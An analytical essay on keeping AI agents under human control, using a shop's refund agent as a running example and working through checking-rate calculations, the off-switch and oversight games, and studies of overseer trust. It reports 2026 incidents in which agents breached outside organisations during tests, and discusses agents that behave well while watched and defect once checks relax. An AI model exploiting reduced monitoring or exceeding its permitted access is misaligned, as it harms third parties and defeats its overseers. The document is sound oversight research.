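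He prefers AI systems that extend human agency. A hospital that uses AI for its own goals acts partly through that system, so controlling it is a kind of organisational self-control. Losing control of it would be a failing, somewhat like a driver losing control of a car after drinking too much. Ishiguro has built a robotic copy of himself, and his control over it might also count as self-control. But if he sold a copy of somebody else to a stranger, the person copied would have good reason to feel uneasy.

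The shop can easily avoid most of this problem, because its agent has no body and doesn't need a woman's name or a cheerful personality to handle refunds. Avoiding it is harder for a company that sells AI companions, because its customers are paying for the resemblance to a person.

Nyholm's favourable verdict on self-control needs a qualification, because one party's self-control can be power over someone else. An insurer with perfect control over its scoring system may use it to overcharge sick people. If the system is an extension of the insurer, then the insurer should answer for the overcharging, but that doesn't make its control good for the people it overcharges.

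### Considerable control and legitimate authority

One reply to the dilemma is that nobody has complete control over a person or an advanced AI system, and nobody has much reason to want it. A jealous man may try to control whom his partner meets, but not how often she blinks. A shop that specified every word of its agent's emails would lose the benefit of having an agent. People usually want considerable control, meaning control that is extensive and dependable enough for their purpose. For the refund agent, this might include limits on payments, a reliable way to pause it and a record of what it did.

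This reply isn't enough by itself, because the jealous man's considerable control over his partner is already bad. It also depends on the claim that control over persons is often legitimate. Teachers control what pupils do in class, and the head of a research project makes sure its members do the work they promised. An employer may have to compensate people whom an employee harms at work, and could hardly accept that duty without some say in how the employee works. If it is acceptable to control a real person in these ways, then controlling a machine in the same ways isn't wrong merely because the machine represents a person.

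The role also limits what control is acceptable. An employer may insist that a baker wash his hands but may not choose his religion. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in the classroom but may not make her bully a classmate. By the same reasoning, the owner of a humanlike therapy robot could control it to keep patients safe and make sure the therapy helps, but making it shout abuse for fun would fall outside its role. A designer can then ask whether a given form of control is more like a reasonable employer's or a controlling partner's.

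The comparison with employment is incomplete, because the baker agreed to the job, receives wages and can leave. A small child hasn't agreed to anything, but her parents' control is supposed to benefit her. A robot has not agreed to being controlled and does not benefit from it. If it has no interests, controlling it does not wrong it, and only the symbolic worry remains. If future systems did have interests, their owners would need a better justification for controlling them than having designed them for that role.

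The strength of the symbolic worry also depends on how people behave. Representing control over persons isn't always wrong, since a film about slavery does so without endorsing it. Nyholm's case would be stronger if commanding humanlike machines made people more domineering towards one another, which researchers could test. Until they do, his argument gives developers a reason to leave out needless human features, but very little reason to leave out the means of stopping a dangerous machine.

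### Cooperation and the people affected

The relational objection is that designers who concentrate on restrictions neglect cooperation between the agent and the people it works for. Suppose the shop adds a prohibition after every mishap until the agent has 40. Each makes sense alone, but together they stop the agent from settling many valid claims, and the employee spends her day on approvals. A more cooperative design would have let the agent ask what the $200 ceiling was for before it split the payment, and the shop could then have written the answer down.

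Lumineau and colleagues' review of research on organisations supports the objection for people, since employees showed more commitment when control came with efforts to build trust. The case is weaker for agents, because nobody has shown that they are capable of commitment. Asking questions may still help, because it provides information that a prohibition doesn't.

The objection also concerns customers. If the shop has set up its agent to pay them as little as possible, more control only makes the agent better at doing so. Amugongo and colleagues would therefore give the people affected a say in choosing the system's goals, which a payment ceiling or pause button cannot do.

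### Why people should stay in charge

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends control against much of this criticism. In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson and Theodorou (2019) argue that keeping AI under human control is necessary and technically manageable. They consider it harder to find the social and political will to hold people accountable for the systems they make and use.

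Bryson and Theodorou give two reasons why control is necessary. The first is that human values, including ethics and even the sense of beauty, developed together with human societies and help to maintain them, so it makes no sense to hand the world over to machines that would enjoy it for us. The second concerns justice. Law works mainly by deterring people, which is possible because they dread loss, isolation and pain. Bryson and Theodorou think that nobody can build a machine that feels such dread throughout its being, and certainly not one whose safety anyone could guarantee. A society that passed responsibility to machines would therefore lose much of its means of preventing harm.

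They see the same danger in some arrangements among people. A shell company separates the people who decide what it does from those who would suffer if it did wrong, and a long chain of command can have a similar effect. People find it easier to make decisions that hurt others when they don't bear the consequences. This reasoning is close to DeBardeleben's point about accountability, but it gives the customer a more direct reason to care about control, because if nobody controls the agent, nobody can fairly be held accountable for what it does to her.

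Bryson and Theodorou propose keeping control through law and design. Designers should divide a system into modules and decide what each one may learn or change. In a driverless car, for example, the module that tracks today's traffic can update without altering the module that maps the roads, and neither needs direct control over whether the car moves. Limits can also make a system better at its job, because it has fewer possibilities to search. Cutting the refund agent's permitted actions from 16 kinds to four reduces the three-step sequences it has to consider from 4,096 to 64. This helps only if the four remaining kinds of action are enough to reach a solution.

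Their optimism about design fits narrow programs better than agents with broad access. They correctly point out that no program for learning chess represents power switches or has access to guns, so none will shoot the person who turns it off. But companies now give agents access to email, files and payment systems, and let them write and run software, because a narrow module couldn't do the work. The boundaries around such an agent are harder to draw correctly.

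Bryson has since presented the argument to members and partners of NATO. *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (Bryson, 2026) aims to help them cooperate by explaining the strengths of both the American and the European approach. A summary of the same title from the Hertie School (2026), where she teaches, reports that she also reviews recent apparent failures of control. She concludes that AI in international security must follow ethical rules, which people must create and safeguard.

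Introducing the chapter, Bryson also mentions its direct language about working with NATO's "electoral autocracies". These are an awkward case for any defence of human control, since control by an autocrat is also human control. Bryson and Theodorou acknowledge that people mostly argue about which part of humanity benefits from technology, and they don't try to settle that. They answer anyone who would leave decisions to machines, but only partly answer Amugongo and colleagues, who want to know which people are in control and whether those affected have a say. Accountability is a necessary start, because a customer can't influence a decision if nobody is accountable for it.

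### Legal limits with trust inside them

A better answer to the cooperative half of the objection comes from work on weapons, where the need for control is hardest to dispute. In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, McFarland observes that developers and lawyers describe the relationship between operators and a system in different terms. Developers want operators to have the right amount of trust in the system, which implies that some of its behaviour will be uncertain. Lawyers and diplomats want to ensure that operators can keep it within tight bounds, and hardly mention trust.

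One model that McFarland uses treats trust as a kind of contract. The human needs the AI to do a specific thing in specific circumstances, such as classifying a possible target as military or civilian and explaining why. Trust is warranted if the system can fulfil the contract. By contrast, a 2021 chairperson's summary from international talks on autonomous weapons lists possible forms of control, including limits on where and when a weapon operates, training requirements, and a person's ability to deactivate it.

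McFarland's solution is for the law to set limits without interfering more than necessary in how people and systems stay within them, and for designers to make sure that operators never have to trust a system beyond those limits. For example, if a rule confines a surveillance drone to one valley for two hours, its operator may have to trust it to choose a sensible route, but not to decide when to return. The shop could likewise fix the ceiling and the right of appeal, and leave the agent free to work out a settlement with the customer.

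Like the relational accounts of power, this solution leaves the controlled party some room for action. It also treats trust and control as complements, because a firm outer limit makes it less risky to trust the system within that limit. McFarland urges caution about the parallel with organisations, because that research concerns relations between people, and notes that very little work has tried to reconcile trust and control in military use.

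His solution works best for exact limits, such as an area or a time, which are easy to write into a rule and enforce. The duty to spare civilians is hard to specify and enforce because it requires judgement about what is in front of the weapon. An operator who relies on the system's classification is trusting it with the most important limit. McFarland recognises part of this difficulty when he says that lawmakers would have to express legal limits in terms that fit how people trust machines. Nobody yet knows how to do that for some duties, and a cautious commander would leave those decisions to a person.

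### The incidents of 2026

Both supporters and critics of control can now cite developers' own reports from 2026. These include OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured.

Supporters of control can say that these agents went as far as weak boundaries let them. A properly isolated test would have protected the outside organisations whatever the agents were trying to do. On this reading, the remedy is sounder engineering and companies that answer for their mistakes, as Bryson and Theodorou recommend.

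Critics can reply that both companies already had the authority, the expertise and good reason to keep their agents contained. OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents until about a week after the attack ended. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the company may have had the causal power to stop the agents, but it lacked the knowledge to use that power in time. Relational critics can add that the organisations harmed had no part in planning the tests.

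The incidents support the practical objection more clearly than the relational one. They show that formal authority didn't keep these agents within their limits, but not that a more cooperative relationship would have, because neither company compared the two. The incidents also come from tests of advanced systems, and companies report failures, not the many days when an agent stays within its limits. The shop therefore can't use these reports to estimate how often its refund agent will overstep. But they are a good reason for the shop to test the agent's limits before relying on them, and to make sure its employee would find out quickly if one failed.

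## How much should an overseer check?

The shop's employee has to check some of the agent's work to notice quickly when one of its limits fails. If trusting includes refraining from checking, the shop can use her checking rate to measure its trust in the agent, with a lower rate meaning more trust. This makes trust a design variable, a quantity that designers can measure and deliberately change. The measure works only if the shop chooses the rate rather than letting it depend on how much time she has.

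### When a check pays

Four quantities decide whether a case is worth checking:

- p, the chance that the agent's decision is wrong
- L, the loss from a wrong decision
- d, the share of wrong decisions that a check catches and corrects
- c, the cost of the check

Without a check, the shop expects to lose p × L on the case. With one, it pays c and still loses (1 − d) × p × L on average, because the employee misses some errors. The check pays if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

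d × p × L > c

Suppose the shop gets 200 larger claims a day, and a wrong decision on one costs $400 in money and lost business. A check takes six minutes of the employee's time at $30 an hour, so c is $3. She catches 80% of errors, so checking pays when p is above 3/(0.8 × 400), or 0.94%. If the agent gets 5% of these claims wrong, a check saves $16 on average. If it gets 0.5% wrong, a check saves only $1.60, which is less than the $3 it costs.

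If every claim in a group has the same p and L, the rule is to check all of them or none. An overall checking rate of, say, 15% makes sense when groups differ. For late parcels, with p at 1% and L at $100, a check saves 80 cents on average but costs $3. The rule can also require more checking than one person can do. At a 5% error rate, all 200 larger claims are worth checking, which would take 20 hours a day. The shop should then hire more reviewers or give the agent less of this work. It shouldn't mistake her low checking rate for justified trust.

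Checks can also do harm. If the employee wrongly overturns one correct decision in 200, and each such mistake also costs $400, the threshold rises from 0.94% to about 1.6%. When the party under review is a person, c may also have to include the hidden costs of control.

### How many error-free cases are enough?

The shop doesn't know p but can estimate it from a random sample. If p were exactly 0.94%, the chance of drawing n correct decisions in a row would be 0.9906ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 320 cases. So if she checks 320 random cases and finds no errors, the shop can be 95% confident that p is below the threshold, provided her checks would have caught every error. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives approximately the same sample size (3/0.0094 ≈ 320).

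Her checks catch only 80% of errors, so at the threshold each check has a 0.8 × 0.94% = 0.75% chance of revealing an error. The shop now needs about 3/0.0075 = 400 clean cases, which takes eight working days at 50 a day. The number of cases needed rises quickly as checks get worse.

| Share of errors a check catches | Chance that a check reveals an error when p is 0.94% | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
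| 100% | 0.94% | 320 |
| 80% | 0.75% | 400 |
| 50% | 0.47% | 640 |
| 20% | 0.19% | 1,600 |

A worse check also raises the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. If she catches only half of the errors, that threshold is 1.5%, and 400 clean cases are again enough to show that p is below it. The shop could then reasonably stop checking every claim, but only because her checks miss so many errors, and it wouldn't have learned that the agent is safe.

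If the 400 cases contain one error, the shop needs about 630 cases in total to reach the same confidence. Small samples reliably find only common failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of whether people still understand the research that AI systems produce for them. If a quarter of the audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. At an error rate of 0.94%, 17 checks that never miss an error would have only a 15% chance of finding at least one.

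### What the rule leaves out

#### Rare, large losses

Suppose that in one case in 100,000 the agent sends customers' payment details to a stranger, and that each leak costs the shop $500,000. A check that caught 80% of these leaks would save $4 a case on average, so by the rule every case is worth checking. But the shop would need about 375,000 clean checks to show that leaks are rarer than one in 100,000, which would take about 30 years at 50 checks a day. That is too slow to rely on sampling, so the shop should block such messages in the software or require approval before they leave. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise recommends concentrating human attention before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse. It also warns that reduced supervision moves verification work elsewhere, for example to deciding beforehand what the agent may do and repairing the results afterwards.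 A low checking rate therefore saves less than it seems to.

The timing of a check matters too. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting each of ten steps wrong, it makes at least one mistake in 40% of its tasks, and a mistake in the first step may affect the nine that follow. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models where to place checks to minimise the time people spend confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. In its experiment with 48 people, checks at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model minimises time, so it wouldn't by itself place a check before a quick step that could do great harm.

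#### Errors that occur together

The sample-size calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the agent is perfect on most days, but on one day in 100 the courier's records fail to load and it gets every claim wrong. Its long-run error rate is 1%, above the threshold. If the shop checks 50 claims on each of eight days, there is a 92% chance that none of those days is a bad one, so the shop would probably find no errors in 400 claims and conclude that p is below 0.94%. Checking some claims every day would at least reveal the bad day when it came.

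Copies of the same model may also fail on the same cases. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), about 30% of agents' answers were wrong or missing. If two agents running on the same model had failed independently, exactly one would have been right in about 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs working on the same task, but this happened in only 19%. The comparison is rough, because the 30% includes missing answers, but it suggests that when one copy fails a task, the other often fails too. A shop that used a second copy of its agent as the checker should expect a low d.

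#### Behaviour that changes

A sample of checked cases shows how reliable an agent was when it handled them, but the supplier may have replaced the agent since. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1, using 2,611 interviews that human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability changed even between the firm's logged updates, perhaps because a supplier can alter a model without changing its name. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new scores, uncertainty about the agent's reliability would be as large as the biggest change they observed around an update. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on one firm and a few sudden shifts in reliability.

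They also give a formula for how often to evaluate an agent that drifts. When each batch of checks is large enough to give a precise estimate, the best interval is

h = √(2 × cost of a batch / weekly growth in the cost of outdated evidence)

If a batch of 100 checks costs $300, and each week without a new batch adds $24 to the weekly cost of acting on an old estimate, the interval h is √(600/24) = 5 weeks. If the agent drifted faster and the $24 rose to $96, the interval would halve. When the shop knows the agent has been updated, it has reason to start a new sample at once.

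The reviewers can change as well. Two people who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, the raw scores hid most of the agent's improvement. A shop that replaces its reviewer could likewise blame the agent for a change in d that came from the new reviewer.

#### Behaviour under observation

An agent might also work more carefully when it can tell that someone will check. The sample would then not show how it handles the other cases. The shop can reduce this problem by having its software pick the random sample only after the agent has decided the cases. That doesn't help if the agent behaves well throughout a trial period and changes once the shop relaxes its checks.

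### Why random checks must continue

If the employee stops checking after 400 clean cases, as the rule seems to allow, the shop will never learn if p rises, because it finds errors only by checking.

Suppose p is really 0.5%, and she keeps checking 20 of the 200 larger claims a day at random. Each check costs $3 and saves $1.60, so by the basic rule the shop loses $28 a day to keep its estimate of p current. Now suppose an update raises p to 5%. Twenty checks a day have a 56% chance of finding at least one error on the first day, and an 80% chance by the second. A single error would be weak evidence of a change, since the checks would find one about every 13 working days at the old rate, but several in a week would be a good reason to check everything. Without the random checks, the shop would keep losing the $2,600 a day that full checking could then save.

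*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) includes random checks in a method for choosing which decisions to review. The agent, or a second program, gives each decision a confidence score from 0 to 1. The employee reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and a random share of the rest. The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target.

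Let the target be 10% and the random share also 10%. The method moves the threshold after each error she finds, by an amount that depends on a step size, here 0.05:

- If a random check finds an error above the threshold, the threshold rises by 0.05 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 0.4. The rise is large because each such error stands for about ten, most of which nobody saw.
- If she finds an error below the threshold, where she reviews everything, it falls by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

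Without the random checks, the threshold could only fall. She would review less and less, however badly the agent handled the claims she skipped.

The method needs no assumptions about how errors arise or how good the confidence scores are. After n errors, the expected share that goes unreviewed is within (1/0.05 + 1/0.1)/n = 30/n of the target, so 1,000 errors bring it within 3 percentage points. An agent that gets 5% of 200 daily claims wrong makes that many errors in 100 working days, but one that gets 0.5% wrong takes 1,000 days, so the guarantee is weakest for the most reliable agents. Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for these agents that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions, which works even when errors are rare.

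They tested their methods on screening harmful requests, annotating interviews and labelling data. The share of errors that escaped review was generally close to the target, but it was slightly above the target for two of the three methods on a set of prompts that included attempts to fool automated judges. They assumed that the reviewer is always right. If 10% of errors never reach the reviewer and the reviewer misses 20% of the rest, 28% get through (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2).

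Random checks also have to lead somewhere. Zhang and Esposito show that evaluation has no value if nobody can respond to what it reveals.

### When trust spreads and when others exploit it

So far the agent's error rate hasn't depended on how much the shop trusts it. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies players who can exploit reduced monitoring. It defines trust as reduced monitoring, drawing partly on Luhmann, and its model extends *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) to more kinds of game.

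In each round of a repeated game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T points and the other gets S. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0, so defecting always earns more within a single round. A player can find out what the other did only by giving up points, usually 0.25 in the model.

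| Strategy | What the player does | When the player checks |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens | Never |
| Always defect | Defects whatever happens | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | Every round |
| Trust-based cooperation | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner has cooperated enough, then simply cooperates, but returns to tit-for-tat for good after catching a defection | Every round at first, then occasionally |
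| Trust-based defection | Cooperates until the partner has come to trust, then always defects | Only at first |

The model has 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more, so successful strategies spread. In the main version, players last 50 rounds on average, and trust-based cooperators start to trust after three rounds and then check one round in four.

Trust can spread because cooperators who trust each other score more. Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.75 points a round, or 37.5 in total, because checking every round lowers their score. Two trust-based cooperators each earn 0.75 points a round for 3 rounds and 0.9375 for the other 47, or about 46.3 in total.

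Exploiting trust is worthwhile when the truster rarely checks or the relationship is short. Let T be 1.5. A trust-based defector who meets a truster gets away with it for four rounds on average and earns 2.25 + 4 × 1.5 = 8.25 points, far less than the 46.3 he could have earned by cooperating. If the truster checked only one round in 100, the defector would earn about 58.7 points by defecting and 49.1 by cooperating. With these payoffs, exploitation becomes worthwhile when the truster checks fewer than about one round in 50. If they met for only six rounds and the truster checked one in four, the defector would earn 5.7 points by defecting and 5.1 by cooperating.

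In the simulations, trust-based cooperation was the most successful strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma when monitoring costs were intermediate. When these costs were high, always defecting became the most common strategy, though cooperation was still more frequent than in populations without the two trust-based strategies. Trust-based cooperation was also common in games with less reason to defect, but it did little to increase cooperation there, because players who always cooperated could do well without any monitoring costs.

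Trust helped more widely when players sometimes defected by mistake. A tit-for-tat player answers every mistake with a defection, which the other player then returns. A truster misses most of the mistakes, so cooperation continues. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust helped most when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of rounds. No single checking rate was best, even within the model. Cutting the checks from 25% of rounds to 4% reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but increased it in the two milder games.

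The shop shouldn't take its checking rate from these figures. The refund agent doesn't copy strategies from richer agents, and it loses nothing by watching the employee. Perret and colleagues also fix the amount of checking in advance and don't let players regain lost trust. But they point out that trust-based defection resembles an AI system that appears to share people's goals until they stop watching closely. Against such a system, a good record alone gives little assurance. Discovery has to stay likely enough, and come soon enough, to limit what the system can gain by changing its behaviour, because an agent that could empty the shop's account in one transfer would need to escape detection only once.

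### The off-switch game

An overseer can save effort if the system asks for help when it needs it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system has reason to let a person decide. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a human decide. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

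Suppose the robot estimates that its action has a 60% chance of gaining the human 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it waits for her decision, and she always decides correctly, she will allow the action only when it helps her, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

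That reason weakens if the human makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is also worth only 2 points. If the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, waiting has no advantage when the human errs just 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

Later work examines human mistakes more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) analyzes the case where the robot can't assume the human is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though uncertainty alone may not be enough. These results apply to a robot that wants to serve the human, and they don't show how to build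 one.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) turns this single decision into a series. At each step, the system chooses to act or ask, and the human chooses at the same time to trust or oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| System asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human may replace the action or stop the system |

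In Overman and Bayati's model, the human can't override a system that acts without asking, so safety depends on whether the system asks. They designed it this way to represent settings where forced intervention is impossible or too expensive.

They prove that if the system benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch can't make the human worse off, provided two conditions hold. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, which means that a shared quantity, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as either player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour. Second, being asked less often must not harm the human in ways the potential doesn't include. They call this the ask-burden assumption because it treats questions as a burden.

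To prove this, suppose the system stops asking about late parcels and gains 2 points. By the first condition, the potential also rises by 2. The human's gain is the rise in the potential plus any other effect on her. If she also saves effort worth 1 point, she gains 3 in total. By the second condition, this other effect can't be negative, so she can't lose.

It could easily be negative in the shop. Questions show the employee how the agent works and keep her in practice, which Bainbridge's operators also needed in order to take over. If going without that practice lost her 3 points that the potential didn't include, she would end up 1 point worse off while the system gained 2.

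The first condition is also demanding. The simplest way to meet both is to give the system and the human identical rewards, but the theorem then shows little, since anything that helps one helps the other. But when rewards differ, a refund agent trained to close cases quickly might gain by not asking while customers lost their refunds. Overman and Bayati also prove an approximate version for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward departs from a shared one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.95, that is 8 points. If the shared reward is 1 point a step, it is worth 20 points in total, so the human could lose up to 40% of it from a 10% departure.

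Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as specifications for designers to meet. This seems right, because there is little reason to expect a commercial agent to meet them by chance. A designer can reward the agent for avoiding unsafe actions and unnecessary questions, but has to specify which actions are unsafe, and can't be sure that the trained agent will pursue only that reward. The result is therefore more useful for systems that fail by accident than for systems with hidden aims.

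Their main test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles tasks such as giving party guests access to a smart lock. After training, the assistant asked the overseer in about 99% of risky situations and 4% of safe ones, and the overseer made similar choices. But the overseer was also a language model, trained on the same reward, and the researchers had set that reward so that selective checking would score higher than always or never checking. The test shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but it doesn't show that a tired employee would check as reliably as the model did.

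The shop can let the agent ask when it is unsure and also have the employee review a random share of the larger claims it settled alone. If she finds errors in 2% of the decisions she reviews, the true error rate is about 2.5%, since she misses a fifth of the errors. That is well above 0.94%, so the agent isn't asking often enough.

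## How can designers measure and change an overseer's trust?

The shop can decide how many cases the employee checks, but not how carefully she reads them. If she trusts the agent more than it deserves, she may approve a claim within seconds of seeing a tidy summary. If she trusts it too little, she may spend six minutes redoing a correct decision. To correct either problem, the shop needs to know how much she trusts the agent and what would change that.

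### What calibrated trust means

Much of the vocabulary for measuring and changing trust comes from *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See. Its central claim, as summarised in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026), is that people rely on a system appropriately when they perceive its trustworthiness accurately. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) distinguishes over-trust, which exceeds the system's reliability and lets serious errors through, from under-trust, which falls short of it and creates needless work.

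Trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong for particular tasks. Lee and See also wanted trust to have resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's capability, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and times. Suppose again that the agent decides 98% of English-language claims correctly but only half of the claims in other languages. An employee who expects it to be right about 95% of the time is well calibrated overall, but she over-trusts it with every claim that isn't in English.

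### Three kinds of measure

The simplest measure is a questionnaire. An employee can rate "I trust this agent" from 1 to 5, but nobody can say whether a 4 is too high for an agent that is right 95% of the time. A more useful question is how many of 100 late-parcel claims she thinks the agent gets right. If she answers 99 and the true figure is 95, she expects one error when there are five.

Ratings can also change because people's standards change. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. Once the tutors could share interesting conversations with each other, they described a new sense of community, but all except one rated the work as equally or less sociable than before. The researchers suspect that the feature made the tutors notice how little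 contact the work still gave them. Similarly, an employee's trust score could fall after a training course that raised their standards, even if they now rely on the agent more sensibly.

Reliance behaviour is the second kind of measure. Software can record how often the employee accepts a decision, how long she takes and how many cases she opens. These records are easy to collect, but a failure can look like a success in them. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, ran an experiment with 360 people in which an assistant sometimes wrote a letter suspending an arrangement when the instruction was to cancel it. When the assistant made this swap, 75.0% of participants sent the suspension letter, and a log of completed tasks would have looked normal. Only 11 of the senders still said at the end that they wanted to cancel, so many of the others may have changed their minds, which the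 log also couldn't have shown.

The third kind compares reliance with correctness. Suppose three reviewers each go through the same 2,000 refund decisions, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions accepted | Wrong decisions overturned | Correct decisions accepted | Correct decisions overturned | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 100 | 1,900 | 0 | 95% |
| Ben | 95 | 5 | 1,805 | 95 | 95% |
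| Cara | 100 | 0 | 1,800 | 100 | 95% |

All three accept 95% of decisions, which is also the agent's accuracy. The agent alone would have made 100 wrong decisions. Ana removes all of them. Ben leaves 95 and adds 95 of his own, so the shop ends up with 190, and with Cara it ends up with 200.

A better score is the overseer's acceptance rate for the agent's correct decisions minus the rate for its wrong ones. It has the same form as Dahl's measure of power, except that it compares cases by whether the agent is right instead of whether A acts. Ana scores 100% − 0% = 100 points. Ben scores 95% − 95% = 0, because he accepts correct and wrong decisions at the same rate. Cara scores about −5.

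To calculate this score, the shop needs an agreed standard for which decisions were wrong. The tutors had no such standard, and one of them realised that he had marked something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but somebody has to decide what the assistant ought to do. The shop, for example, would have to decide whether a cracked lid counts as damage before it could say that the employee had missed a damaged blender.

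Planted errors help because the shop knows the right answer in advance. If the employee catches about 80%, the shop needs about 61 planted errors to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. At two a day, that takes just over six weeks. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or she may learn to spot the fakes.

### What approval habits can show

Developers have far more data on reliance than on correctness. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and takes this as a sign that manual review can become a habit. But a user like Ana would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe. Anthropic's test with a clearly dangerous command provides some data on correctness. The paid testers accepted the command 86.4% of the time, only about 11 points below the 97%. That gap is much closer to Ben's score than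 to Ana's, though the comparison is rough because it sets ordinary users against paid testers and rests on one kind of dangerous prompt.

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, experienced users approved actions automatically more often and also interrupted more. Another limit of the study is that its figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study was published, a user must have averaged about five a day, including weekends. The study's "experienced" users are therefore very heavy users, and someone who takes two years to reach 750 sessions may behave differently.

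The study also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a set of notes on the study. The growth stayed smooth when new models came out. Anthropic infers that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. It also interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a steady growth in trust. But users may also have started to assign longer tasks, which would lengthen the longest stretches without any change in trust.

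Such data are good evidence of how people redistribute their attention when they are free to do so, but they can't show whether giving the agent more freedom was justified. To find out, researchers could follow the same users from their 50th session to their 750th and have experts judge a random sample of the actions nobody reviewed. Automatic approval has also become harder to interpret since Anthropic made it the default on most plans, because users who have it on may trust the agent or may never have opened the settings.

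### Showing uncertainty

One way to change trust is to include a warning in the system's answers when they may be wrong. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. People shown the first-person version still followed some wrong answers.

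*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that marked student tests, then designed the interface they would have liked. Three of the four groups wanted to see how certain the AI was. One participant would have started with the grades the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most".

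That plan works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose it makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims and marks 100 claims as uncertain. If 40 of the errors are among the marked claims, the employee can find up to 40 by checking them, compared with about five if she checks 100 claims at random. If only five are among them, the marks are no better than chance, and they do harm by making her less wary of the 900 unmarked claims, which contain the other 45 errors. The shop should therefore compare the error rates of marked and unmarked claims before it shows her the marks.

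### Deciding before seeing the advice

An overseer can also commit to her own answer before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people who had to make meals healthier by swapping ingredients. Some people chose a swap before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply adding explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more.

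Writing their own answer first doesn't help people much if they don't know what to look for. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) describes a study in which 300 people each wrote a message, such as a reply to their mother's question about work. They then saw an AI agent's version that gave away something sensitive, such as the employer's confidential plans. Of the participants, 48.0% preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. Harmful disclosures rose from 15.7% in people's own drafts to 38.4% in the messages they chose, or to 55.0% counting the agent's message whenever someone liked both.

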